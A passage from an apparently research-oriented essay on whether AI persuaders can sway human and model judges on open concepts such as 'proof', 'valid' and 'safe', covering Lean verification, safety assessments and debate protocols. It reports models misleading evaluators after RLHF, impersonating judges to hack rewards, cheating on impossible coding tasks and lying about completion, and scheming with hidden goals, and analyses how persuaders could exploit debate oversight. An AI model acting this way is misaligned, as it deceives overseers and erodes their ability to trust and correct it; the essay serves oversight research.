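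It is uncertain how much of this carries over to specialists, since these participants were members of the public judging public policy. The AI's lead over its human rivals was slightly smaller among participants who already knew more about an issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. But knowing a fair amount about an issue such as rent control is very different from having twenty years' experience certifying industrial controllers.

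The AI may also be less persuasive when a concept is open, because its advantage came from supplying information. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI dialogues about conspiracy theories, similarly found that the AI's effect dropped sharply when it had to argue without evidence, but held up when it simply offered relevant facts and had no instruction to persuade. In an open case, the panel may already have all the facts about the controller. The persuader could still offer many precedents, analogies and possible consequences, but nobody has measured whether these persuade people as well as facts do.

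*Just the Facts* also suggests that a warning gives weak protection. Telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably reduce its effect, and their belief in the conspiracy still fell by 9 points on average.

### When the judge is a model

Developers often use models as judges, but a plausible explanation can lead these judges to accept more wrong answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, showed 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. They sometimes added an explanation that supported the answer. The judges rejected 42% of wrong answers without an explanation, but only 30% with a plain one.

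They also rejected fewer correct answers, 13% instead of 23%. To separate poorer judgement from greater leniency, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory. If w is the share of wrong answers a judge rejects, r is the share of right answers it rejects, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

d′ = z(w) − z(r) and c = ½[z(w) + z(r)].

A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling right from wrong, and a lower c means it accepts more readily. With the average rates above, d′ hardly changes (0.54 to 0.61) while c drops from −0.46 to −0.84, so the explanations made the judges more willing to accept but left them about as discerning as before.

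An open case has no right answer, so d′ can't be measured, only the judge's readiness to accept. If explanations also make judges readier to accept answers in open cases, they change which cases the concept covers. This is an extrapolation, because Cai and colleagues tested only questions with known answers.

The persuader may not need rhetoric. Arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques worked no better on average than plain explanations, and how rhetorical an argument sounded was unrelated to how well it worked. Two of the newer judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although Luna became more lenient on a separate set of images.

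A persuader's status can also influence a model judge. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that models tend to resist junior clinicians and defer to specialists, and that physicians are more persuasive when they merely claim a strong track record. An AI persuader could easily make the same claim.

### Training on human approval

The best-known evidence that ordinary training produces persuasive models now looks weaker than it did. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied training with a reward model, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. After training, the model was hardly more accurate, but evaluators accepted 65% of its wrong answers,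 up from 41%. In a programming task, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) later examined the original study's code. The reward model was never given the story, and the model in training was given only the opening, which in 86–88% of examples was too little to determine the answer. The model in training therefore could not learn to answer those questions correctly and had little to gain except by sounding right. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll gave both models the full story, switched to a newer base model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, and the misleading pattern disappeared.

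They reran only one of the three original set-ups and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that withholding the story imitates real supervision, because people rarely have time to check long documents, and they stand by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended.

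The critics seem right about ordinary questions. If the reward model can check answers against the story, training rewards true answers, and the 2024 figures are a poor guide to what normal training does. Open cases, however, resemble the flawed set-up more than the repaired one. Giving the reward model another document would not settle whether "safe" covers a controller without an override, so training does not reward accuracy in such cases and might reward persuasiveness.

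Another reason not to make too much of this is that the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy disappeared when Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cut the stories again but kept the newer model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, where it had little room to fall, so it is hard to tell what the model was learning instead.

### Specialists and their own terms

The closest evidence on how an AI influences specialists comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, some of them with help from GPT-4. Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by 12 percentage points compared with no help, partly because GPT-4 was itself more often right when it reasoned in steps.

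The format of GPT-4's answer also seemed to affect how often the radiologists followed its wrong advice. When its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, they followed it 30% of the time after a step-by-step account and 80% of the time after a ranked list of possible diagnoses. These figures come from a few cases, and the cases it got wrong differed between formats. If the difference is real, specialists may find it easier to resist an argument they can inspect than a confident list of diagnoses.

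A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, comes closer to the use of a technical term. Radiologists sorted mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks, after seeing a suggestion they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced.

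Both studies used cases with known answers, and neither AI was trying to persuade anyone. No known study shows AI arguments changing how specialists apply a technical term to new cases that its past use leaves open. The research on judges whose standards drift did not include a persuader, and debate trials have mostly used questions that have correct answers. The threat depends on AI being able to change specialists' usage in this way, which is still an inference from related results.

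An experiment could test it directly, for example with toxicologists and the word "safe":

1. One group of toxicologists reads short files on invented food additives and marks every verdict it considers reasonable. The researchers keep the additives for which most of the group accepts both "safe" and "unsafe", and add some settled cases for comparison.
2. A second group rules on these additives. For each file, chance decides whether an AI argues for "safe", argues for "unsafe" or only summarises the file. The AI may not add any facts about the additive.
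3. After ruling, each toxicologist predicts what the additive would do to the people who eat it, without using the word "safe".
4. Two weeks later, the same toxicologists rule without any AI on new additives that raise the same issue, such as a heritable change to gut bacteria.

The main result would be how much more often the verdict is "safe" when the AI argues for "safe" than when it argues for "unsafe". This is the reversed-stakes test with the judge's verdict as the outcome. If this difference is large for open cases and small for settled ones, the AI is exploiting the openness of the concept and not just general deference. If the toxicologists' predictions stay the same while their verdicts differ, the AI has changed how they use the word rather than what they believe about the additive. The rulings two weeks later would show whether the new use lasts.

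A wide gap wouldn't prove manipulation, since good arguments should change people's minds. The summaries provide a baseline. If 50% say "safe" after a summary, 52% after an argument for "safe" and 20% after an argument for "unsafe", the case against the additive is probably just stronger. If the figures are 50%, 65% and 35%, the verdict depends on which side the AI takes.

The study would not have to be huge. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 45% and 55%, it would need about 390 verdicts for each side of the argument, or perhaps twice that, because one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other. The radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues gave 2,020 verdicts. Additional groups could face an AI whose replies are limited to human length and speed, or a human toxicologist arguing the same side, to test whether the limit that worked with the public also works with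 experts.

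## What checking can settle about "proof", "valid" and "safe"

A persuader can argue only over the part of a verdict that no mechanical check settles. For "proof", this part can be very small, because a computer can check every step and people need to read only a single statement. Statistics settles less about whether an experiment is "valid". Whether something is "safe" depends most on judgement, and some developers plan to hand part of that judgement to AI systems.

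### Redefining a polyhedron to save a theorem

Waismann once suggested that mathematical concepts are closed, unlike "cat" or "gold". Shapiro (2025) calls this "not quite right". The best-known evidence against it comes from *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), in which the philosopher Imre Lakatos retold the history of a theorem as an argument between a teacher and students.

The theorem is about polyhedra, solids with flat faces such as cubes and pyramids. If V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces, then V − E + F = 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped cavity sealed inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

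If a polyhedron is any solid bounded by flat faces, the hollow cube counts as a polyhedron and the theorem is false. But if a polyhedron is a single connected surface made of polygons, the hollow cube is two polyhedra, one inside the other. Each gives 2, so the theorem holds. Nobody needed to choose between these definitions while the examples were cubes and pyramids.

Lakatos called narrowing a definition to exclude an awkward case "monster-barring." One of the students does this whenever someone raises a counterexample. A student who wanted to defeat the theorem would prefer the wider definition, so both sides have a motive for their reading of the word. Lakatos thought it better to look for the step of the proof that fails. The standard proof removes one face and stretches the rest of the surface flat, which is impossible with the hollow cube. The theorem can therefore be restricted to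 polyhedra that can be stretched flat after a face is removed, and it then holds whether or not the hollow cube counts as a polyhedron.

*The Problem of Open Texture in Mathematics* (2024) uses the same disputed definition and adopts Lakatos's idea that informal proofs use open-textured concepts while formal proofs use precise, closed ones. But once someone has stipulated a precise definition, it is less clear that the proof is about what people originally asked about.

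### Four colours and a proof nobody could read

The meaning of "proof" came into dispute after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and had a computer check them, which was far too much work to do by hand.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepts the four-color result as a theorem has changed the concept of proof. Mathematicians could read earlier proofs from beginning to end, but part of this one rested on a computer run, which Tymoczko compared to an experiment. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that only the means of checking had changed. In Teller's view, people need to survey a proof to recognise it, but being surveyable isn't what makes it a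 proof.

This resembles the controller without a human override. In earlier proofs, the steps followed from one another and a person could read them. The four-colour proof separated these two features, and past use of "proof" arguably didn't settle which of them mattered. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that the proof checker Coq verified in full, including the part that Appel and Haken had left to their own programs. That dealt with worries about programming errors, but the proof was no easier to read. People who only want to know whether four colours suffice no longer have much reason to care whether Tymoczko or Teller was right, though people who want to understand why they suffice still do.

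Philosophers still disagree about how far such checking captures what mathematicians mean by a proof. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, uses "the standard view" for the claim that a proof is rigorous if and only if someone could routinely translate it into a formal one. Hamami notes that this view has been heavily criticised. The word "routinely" also leaves some room for argument. Shapiro and Roberts (2021), in *Open Texture and Mathematics*, connect mathematics' resistance to open texture with its insistence on proof and rigour. Zayton (2022) argues that informal proofs have virtues that reduce the danger from open-textured concepts, and that formal axioms might remove the open texture altogether, but with drawbacks.

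A mathematical concept can also begin open and become closed. Shapiro argued in a 2006 essay, *Computability, Proof, and Open-Texture*, that this happened to "computable". Before the 1930s, it was unclear whether something should count as computable if the calculation was too long for anyone to finish. Alan Turing's definition includes such cases, and mathematicians adopted it.

### What Lean checks

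Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs. Its small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every inference follows from the definitions and a few permitted axioms, so persuasive wording has no effect on the result.

A proof assistant's kernel checks a proof against its encoded statement, but this doesn't establish that the statement faithfully represents the intended problem, as *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of research problems written in Lean, calls an unfaithful statement a misformalization. This may happen because the translator misstated a clear problem, the problem left out details, or the written problem didn't say what its author meant.

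The last of these probably happened with problem 124 of Paul Erdős, a mathematician who posed many hundreds of problems. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, proved a version of it in Lean. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, wrote in the forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025) that somebody who knew Erdős's problems should first confirm that the statement was right. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects the problems, then explained that Erdős had posed two versions and that Aristotle had solved the easier one.

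The two versions look very similar. With the bases 3, 4 and 7, the question in both is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct powers of 3, distinct powers of 4 and distinct powers of 7. (Other bases qualify if the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1, as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 does here.) The easy version counts 1 as a power of each base, since any base to the power 0 is 1, while the hard version excludes it.

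If 1 is allowed, the available numbers in order are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. A known result, Brown's criterion, implies that such a list can make every whole number if it starts with 1 and no later term exceeds the sum of all earlier terms by more than 1. Let x be the next term. The powers of d below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), so the earlier terms add up to at least

(x − 1)(1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6) = x − 1.

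The criterion therefore holds at every step, which solves the easy version. Without the 1s, the list starts with 3 and the argument fails immediately.

Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion. Boris Alexeev, who ran Aristotle on the problem, believed the Lean statement was faithful to the version on the website. So the system solved the problem as written, and there is no sign that it searched for a mistake in the wording. But rewarding a system for each solved problem would give it an incentive to prefer problems with such mistakes, much as the models that Liu and colleagues trained on regulations became better at finding gaps in them.

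Problem 728 turned out better because people chose which reading the AI had to solve. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the problem was vague and that the AI first solved one version of it. Forum participants then decided which version they took to be the real problem, and the AI extended its argument to cover that one too.

*LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind graded 200 AI solutions to Erdős problems and found only 6.5% "meaningfully correct". It adds that a complete Lean proof closes this gap. That is true for solutions with a faulty step, but Lean would still accept a flawless proof of a misread problem, as it did with Erdős problem 124.

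### What the 2026 proofs are proofs of

In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any space topologically equivalent to the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it. Lean has verified that at least one exception, called an "exotic" sphere, exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture.

Lean has checked that an exotic sphere exists, but it hasn't checked the six papers OpenAI released with the result, which contain much more. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean theorem doesn't cover the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres or the exact value of a geometric quantity called the Yamabe invariant. The methods also differ. The lead paper distinguishes its spheres from the ordinary one using Khovanov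 homology, a tool from knot theory, while the Lean proof counts objects called nonabelian monopoles.

The definition matters more for OpenAI's result on the Fourier transform. The transform breaks a signal into frequencies, and the fast Fourier transform, the standard algorithm, does this for N samples in about N log N operations. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that the minimum is about N times the square root of log N. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes the theorem's model of computation, a circuit in which each gate forms a weighted sum of two available values, using any constants. The theorem counts only the gates. It leaves out the work of moving data and preparing the constants, which may be enormous numbers.

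Jacques Morgenstern proved in 1973 that about N log N gates are necessary if no constant in the circuit is larger than 1 in absolute value. So the fast Fourier transform is optimal up to a constant factor for circuits with that limit, but not for circuits without it. Both theorems are correct, so a persuader could truthfully tell a hospital that its scanner's algorithm isn't optimal, and the hospital might waste a lot of money. When N is a million, the square root of log N is only about 4.5, so a new algorithm would at best need a fourth or a fifth of the operations, and hidden constant factors could cancel that gain. Maier expects scanners to keep using the old algorithm.

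Readers can at least read the theorem's statement, because the Lean version is short and readable even though the paper is 41 pages long. A blogger who writes as Ikesan rebuilt the formal proof and also tested a version of the statement with the exponent changed from 1/2 to 1/3, which the checker rejected. This kind of test can catch a statement that the proof doesn't support, but not a true statement that people will misunderstand.

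The same release includes a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. A Russian news report, *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), notes that the paper covers circuits that can divide, while the Lean statement covers only circuits that can't. The difference is probably minor, but to see that, a reader has to know Volker Strassen's 1973 result that division doesn't help with this kind of problem over infinite fields.

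People may also disagree about whether Lean has checked a particular written proof. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the written proof with the Lean code and found that they differ. One estimate requires control of four extra derivatives of a function in the written proof and five in the Lean code. Another has a different bound, reached in a different way.

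They give a much simpler example of how this can happen. Someone gave a chatbot a wrong proof of a true theorem about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot returned a correct proof with the right factors, so the user could not tell from it whether the original argument was valid.

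Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the written Navier–Stokes proof is correct. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Wagner (2026) argues in *This proof which is not one* that what counts as the same proof depends on context, so there may be no general rule for counting them. How they are counted matters little to someone who only needs the theorem. But an engineer who relies on the four-derivative estimate because "the proof is in Lean" is relying on something Lean hasn't checked.

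### An experiment without precedent

An experiment is valid if it supports the conclusion people draw from it. Statistics can show how easily chance would produce the result, but this is only part of what "valid" means.

For example, *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests AI systems on 68 Erdős problems that were unsolved in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean on a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%).

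Lean makes the marking indisputable, and a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 10.2% for the success rate. However, this calculation treats the 68 problems as a random sample of similar ones, and Bloom picked them from 652 open problems because they seemed especially difficult and interesting. A company that wanted a more impressive score could pick 68 of the others, and Lean would mark those just as strictly. Whether 3% is low is also a matter of judgement, since a good mathematician might solve none of Bloom's 68 problems in a year.

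A correct proof can be weak evidence of the ability of the model that produced it. Earlier in 2026, another internal OpenAI model disproved a geometric conjecture that Erdős had posed 80 years before, and many people took this as evidence of a leap in ability. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* objects that the experiment had no controls. The conjecture might have been unusually easy, or OpenAI might have tried many problems until it found one the model could solve. A mathematician then got a publicly available model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, to reproduce the result. This comparison is also flawed, because someone who already knows that a conjecture is false can steer a model towards a disproof.

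Experiments with a new design require even more judgement. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its next model has a secret goal. It trains 100 copies of an older model, implants a secret goal in 50 chosen at random, and tests a new detector on all 100. The detector flags 45 of the 50 copies with a secret goal and 5 of the 50 without one. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference, and the 95% interval for the detection rate is 78% to 97%.

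The developer then runs the detector on the next model, and it flags nothing. If the developer previously put the chance of a secret goal at 10%, Bayes' rule now gives

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 1.2%.

The two ends of the interval for the detection rate give a chance of between 0.4% and 2.6% that the model has a secret goal. But suppose secret goals that arise by accident during training are so unlike implanted ones that the detector flags them no more often than it flags innocent models. Then the test has provided no information, and the chance is still 10%. Testing another thousand copies with implanted goals would narrow the first range, but it wouldn't help the developer choose between that range and 10%.

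An experiment has internal validity if its comparison was sound, and external validity if its result carries over to other cases. Drug researchers who test on mice also face doubts about external validity, but they have decades of results showing how often findings in mice fail to hold in humans. Nobody has a comparable record for implanted goals. A persuader arguing for the detector can therefore call the experiment valid, point to its flawless randomisation and let the reviewers assume that the result carries over to other cases.

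### Assessing safety when nobody is scheming

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the relevance of such an experiment as an example of a judgement that stays difficult even after someone has broken a safety assessment into small parts. The paper discusses plans to have AI agents do alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. The agents and their human colleagues would produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective).

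Their argument starts from the difference between crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, and fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, although they would struggle to write down the rule. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically wrong. The argument doesn't assume that the agents doing the research are scheming.

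Much of a safety assessment falls into this last group. Developers can't put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they use proxies, such as honesty tests or probes of the model's internal workings, and have to judge what these imply. In most sciences, later results expose a bad judgement, but here that might happen only after a dangerous model has been deployed.

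Training on reviewers' approval makes this worse. Suppose an agent's reports contain 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so they find 50 of the 100. Suppose also that each round of training reduces each kind of error by the percentage that reviewers caught.

| | Errors that reviewers find | Errors that reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|
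| Before training | 50 | 50 |
| After one round | 9 | 41 |
| After two rounds | 4.5 | 36.5 |

The reviewers see a 91% improvement, while the number of errors they miss has fallen by only 27%. The research in this example improves, but the reviewers' confidence in it would probably grow much faster, even though nobody has tried to deceive them.

Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names the file for a secret test "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer who has never seen a person do this may not think to check file names.

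Sound pieces of research can still add up to a bad assessment. Suppose ten tests each have a 30% chance of missing a scheming model. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. But if all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong and every test fails as a result, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%. A computer can do either calculation, but somebody has to decide how much the tests have in common. Agents that share their training may also share blind spots that nobody has listed.

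It is hard to say how serious this already is. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 lied about finishing such a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that models will produce convincing bad work, but they cover only the cases people caught. To study the cases people miss, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that only specialists can judge, so that the specialists' verdicts show what other people overlooked.

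Most of these problems are about error. Whether a model is scheming is mainly a matter of fact, even if nobody can find out, so an assessment that puts the risk at 1% can be wrong. Calling a model "safe" also requires someone to decide how much risk to accept, as with the controllers.

The two problems occur together when the assessments change. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to take over more of the writing, and their assessments to rely increasingly on concepts and structures that people don't know. Suppose an assessment concludes that a model has property Q, which an agent defined last month and which has predicted good behaviour in every test so far. The reviewers have to decide whether having Q amounts to being safe. They have never used either word for such a case, and the only researchers with any experience of Q are the agents. If the reviewers decide that it does, later agents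 will aim for Q, and any flaw in its definition will spread to their work. Lean could check a proof that the model has Q, but the reviewers would still have to decide whether that makes the model safe.

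## Whether an opposing AI protects the judge

A second AI system could at least tell those reviewers that they have a decision to make. If one system argues that having property Q makes a model safe, a rival rewarded for the opposite verdict has a reason to point out a stricter reading of "safe", under which Q is not enough. The reviewers would then see two admissible extensions of "safe" and could choose between them knowingly. Debate ought to be good at this, because it rewards each system for finding what the other left out.

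But seeing the choice doesn't settle it. Economic theory suggests that two opposed persuaders may leave a judge believing what she did before. The proven guarantees for debate also assume that people almost always answer the small questions at the end correctly.

### What debate needs from its judges

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI research agent honest. They compare debate to an enormous computation called M, which writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge rule at the end of each branch. M is too large to run, so two skilled debaters follow a single branch instead, in the hope of reaching the result M would have given. That result is only as good as the rulings at the ends of the branches. Judges' random errors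 should average out over training, but systematic errors would not, and Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts to secure.

Breaking a question into parts usually makes it easier. "Is this controller safe?" can be split into "How often does it fail?", "Did the tests resemble a real factory?" and "Can an operator stop it?", each of which a judge can answer from one file. But someone also has to decide whether "safe" requires an override. Splitting that question further won't help, because it is already short and the difficulty is in deciding what "safe" means.

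The sketch avoids much of this problem by covering only conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and leaving out value judgements. It also defines honesty as giving correct answers, so an agent arguing about an open case could be neither honest nor dishonest. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* likewise assumes that an AI's outputs have a quality that is knowable in theory, even if nobody can judge it immediately. That assumption is sensible for studying biased judges, but it excludes open cases.

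### A budget for human error

Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, proposed in May 2025 a way for debate to cope with judges who are sometimes wrong. The proposal models the human as an oracle, H, which takes a question and returns an answer. (The answer may vary from one occasion to the next, as people's answers do.) Let μ be a probability distribution over questions. The assumption is that, for a question x drawn from μ,

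Pr(H is wrong about x) ≤ ε.

Nobody has to know which questions the human gets wrong. One debater, Alice, tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. Bob gets an extra right:

1. Bob chooses a rule R that marks the questions on which he rejects the human's answer.
2. R may mark at most a fraction ε of questions, again measured under μ.
3. Alice and Bob debate as usual until they reach a question for the human.
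4. If R marks that question, Bob can replace the human's answer with any answer he likes. Otherwise the human's answer stands.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that still holds despite errors on any ε-fraction of questions. Suppose μ gives equal weight to 1,000 questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overwrite ten answers. Alice claims that most of 101 test reports are sound, and whether each report is sound is one of the questions. If people judge 70 reports sound, Bob can reduce that to 60, and Alice keeps her majority. If they judge 55 sound, he can reduce that to 45, and she loses even if people were right about all 55.

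The rule R is too big for Bob to write down, so Irving borrowed the technique of using a saved copy from cross-examination. The system saves a copy of Bob once he has seen the question under debate, asks the copy about one query at a time, and resets it after each answer. Drawing sample questions from μ shows whether the copy rejects too many. But the copy would need to have thought through a great many possible questions in advance.

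This rule stops a persuader from winning by relying on a favourable definition of a contested word. Suppose Alice's case for certifying the controller depends on the answer to "Is a machine safe if it rarely fails but nobody can stop it?" Bob can defeat her case by overwriting that single answer, so Alice needs a case that works whichever way people answer. But she would lose in the same way if she relied on the opposite answer to argue that the controller was *unsafe*, so the rule decides an open case against whichever side has to prove its claim.

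### Questions nobody normally asks

Irving pointed out that the proposal was misleading unless it specified μ. μ could be the natural distribution, meaning the questions that people normally receive, or the distribution of questions that trained debaters end up putting to the judge. The two can differ greatly, because debaters may learn to steer towards odd questions, most of which could be among the small fraction that people get wrong.

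For example, suppose 1 in 500 ordinary questions about machines is about a machine without an override, and people get all of these wrong and everything else right. Their error rate on ordinary questions is 0.2%, but if 80% of debates end with a question about a machine without an override, their error rate in debates is 80%.

This problem is most extreme in unprecedented cases. People have received almost no questions about a new kind of machine, so a small ε under the natural distribution doesn't show how well they would judge it. A persuader that also designs the machine can produce such cases on purpose.

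Neither candidate for μ handles these cases well. Under the natural distribution, all the questions about a new design might fit within Bob's budget. He could then overwrite them all, and even an honest Alice with a good design couldn't win. Under the distribution that arises in debates, Bob could overwrite only a small share of those questions, but the guarantee would require people to be right about nearly all the others, which is what's in doubt. One advantage of the debate distribution is that anyone can find out what it is by watching the trained debaters.

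A comment on the proposal made a similar point about computer programs. In its example, the human is replaced by an oracle that always knows whether a program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny share of the questions about all programs, so Bob can overwrite every relevant answer. Alice then loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle, even though the oracle itself is never wrong.

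### How anyone would measure the error rate

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, objected that no experiment could verify ε. Counting people's errors requires knowing the right answers, and there is no source of right answers for many of the questions people would have to judge.

The reply contained two suggestions for setting ε. The first was to compare ordinary verdicts with those of a larger team with more expertise and more time, which will be more accurate for some questions. If the larger team overturned 3 verdicts out of 200, 1.5% would be a reasonable estimate, provided the evaluator knew the distribution μ and had drawn the 200 from it. The second, which by the reply's own account "isn't amazing", was for developers to raise ε until the system stopped making progress on, say, safety research, and then lower it a little.

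Extra effort works well for questions that are hard but have a settled answer, such as whether a long proof has a gap. On an open question, a year's work by twenty toxicologists might produce only a more precise account of how they disagree. That would still be useful, because if two careful panels working separately agree on nearly everything but keep splitting over machines without an override, the evaluator has probably found an open case. Choosing ε by how much human error the protocol can tolerate and still be useful seems weaker, because it doesn't show how much error there is.

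### Newer protocols

Theorists have since looked for protocols in which no conclusion depends on a few doubtful answers. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a protocol in which one system splits a claim into parts and the other estimates how probable each part is. Its guarantee requires stability, meaning that small changes in those probabilities must not change the result. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers the same class of problems with a stronger guarantee, that honesty is the best strategy on every question, not just on average. In this protocol, one debater, Alice, splits her claim into parts. The other, Bob, either wins by showing that the split is too sensitive to small errors or picks one part to dispute.

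Their example is a claim that counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 do, when the real number is at most 49. At least 17 of her 66 must be false, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding a false one by picking at random. If she says that only 50 do, a single mistake could overturn her argument, and Bob can object that it is too sensitive.

This rule would not stop the argument about the controller. Alice could split "this controller is safe" into the claims that it fails once in a million hours and that a controller which fails so rarely is safe. With only two claims, Bob can find a false one at least half the time, so the split isn't sensitive in the relevant sense. He disputes the claim about the word "safe", and a person has to rule on it. Li and colleagues also treat that person's answers as fixed, so their analysis doesn't cover a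 persuader who can change them.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the debate with proofs that a system gives to a verifier. Both this paper and the more recent *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) cover computations whose output stays the same if a small fraction of the human answers change. *How to Avoid Debate* suggests that people could make a task robust in this way by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people.

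Taking a majority vote among many judges works well against random mistakes, but on an open question it could help a persuader. Suppose people are evenly split over whether to call something "safe", and the persuader raises each person's chance of saying "safe" to 65%. If they answer independently, a majority of nine people will say "safe" 83% of the time, and a majority of 101 will say it 99.9% of the time.

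### An opponent during training

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also tested debate in practice in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the version without debate, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted on whether its final answer was correct. The model learned to impersonate the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did so about 90% of the time. Its reward kept rising as its accuracy fell.

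In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received the share of the judge's votes that did not go to the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than how high the peak was, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

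The critic learned to point out steps that the solution had skipped. It also learned to nitpick ambiguous wording, asking, for instance, whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The nitpicking sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority. Prompting the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference in the end, because the reward favoured attacking them.

So an opposing AI can learn to raise rival readings without being told to, as it must to protect the judge. But if it raises them almost everywhere, its warnings carry little information. Suppose it complains about ambiguity in 95% of open cases and 90% of settled ones. A panel that thought a case had a 20% chance of being open should raise that estimate only to 21% after hearing the complaint.

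Kenton and colleagues also limited the critic to 150 words because, without a limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. They acknowledge that this leaves little room for a subtle point. A critic might mention the missing override in 150 words, but explaining why "safe" should require one could easily take more.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic is useful, without training the models. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared each of five model pairings with a version in which only the proposer spoke.

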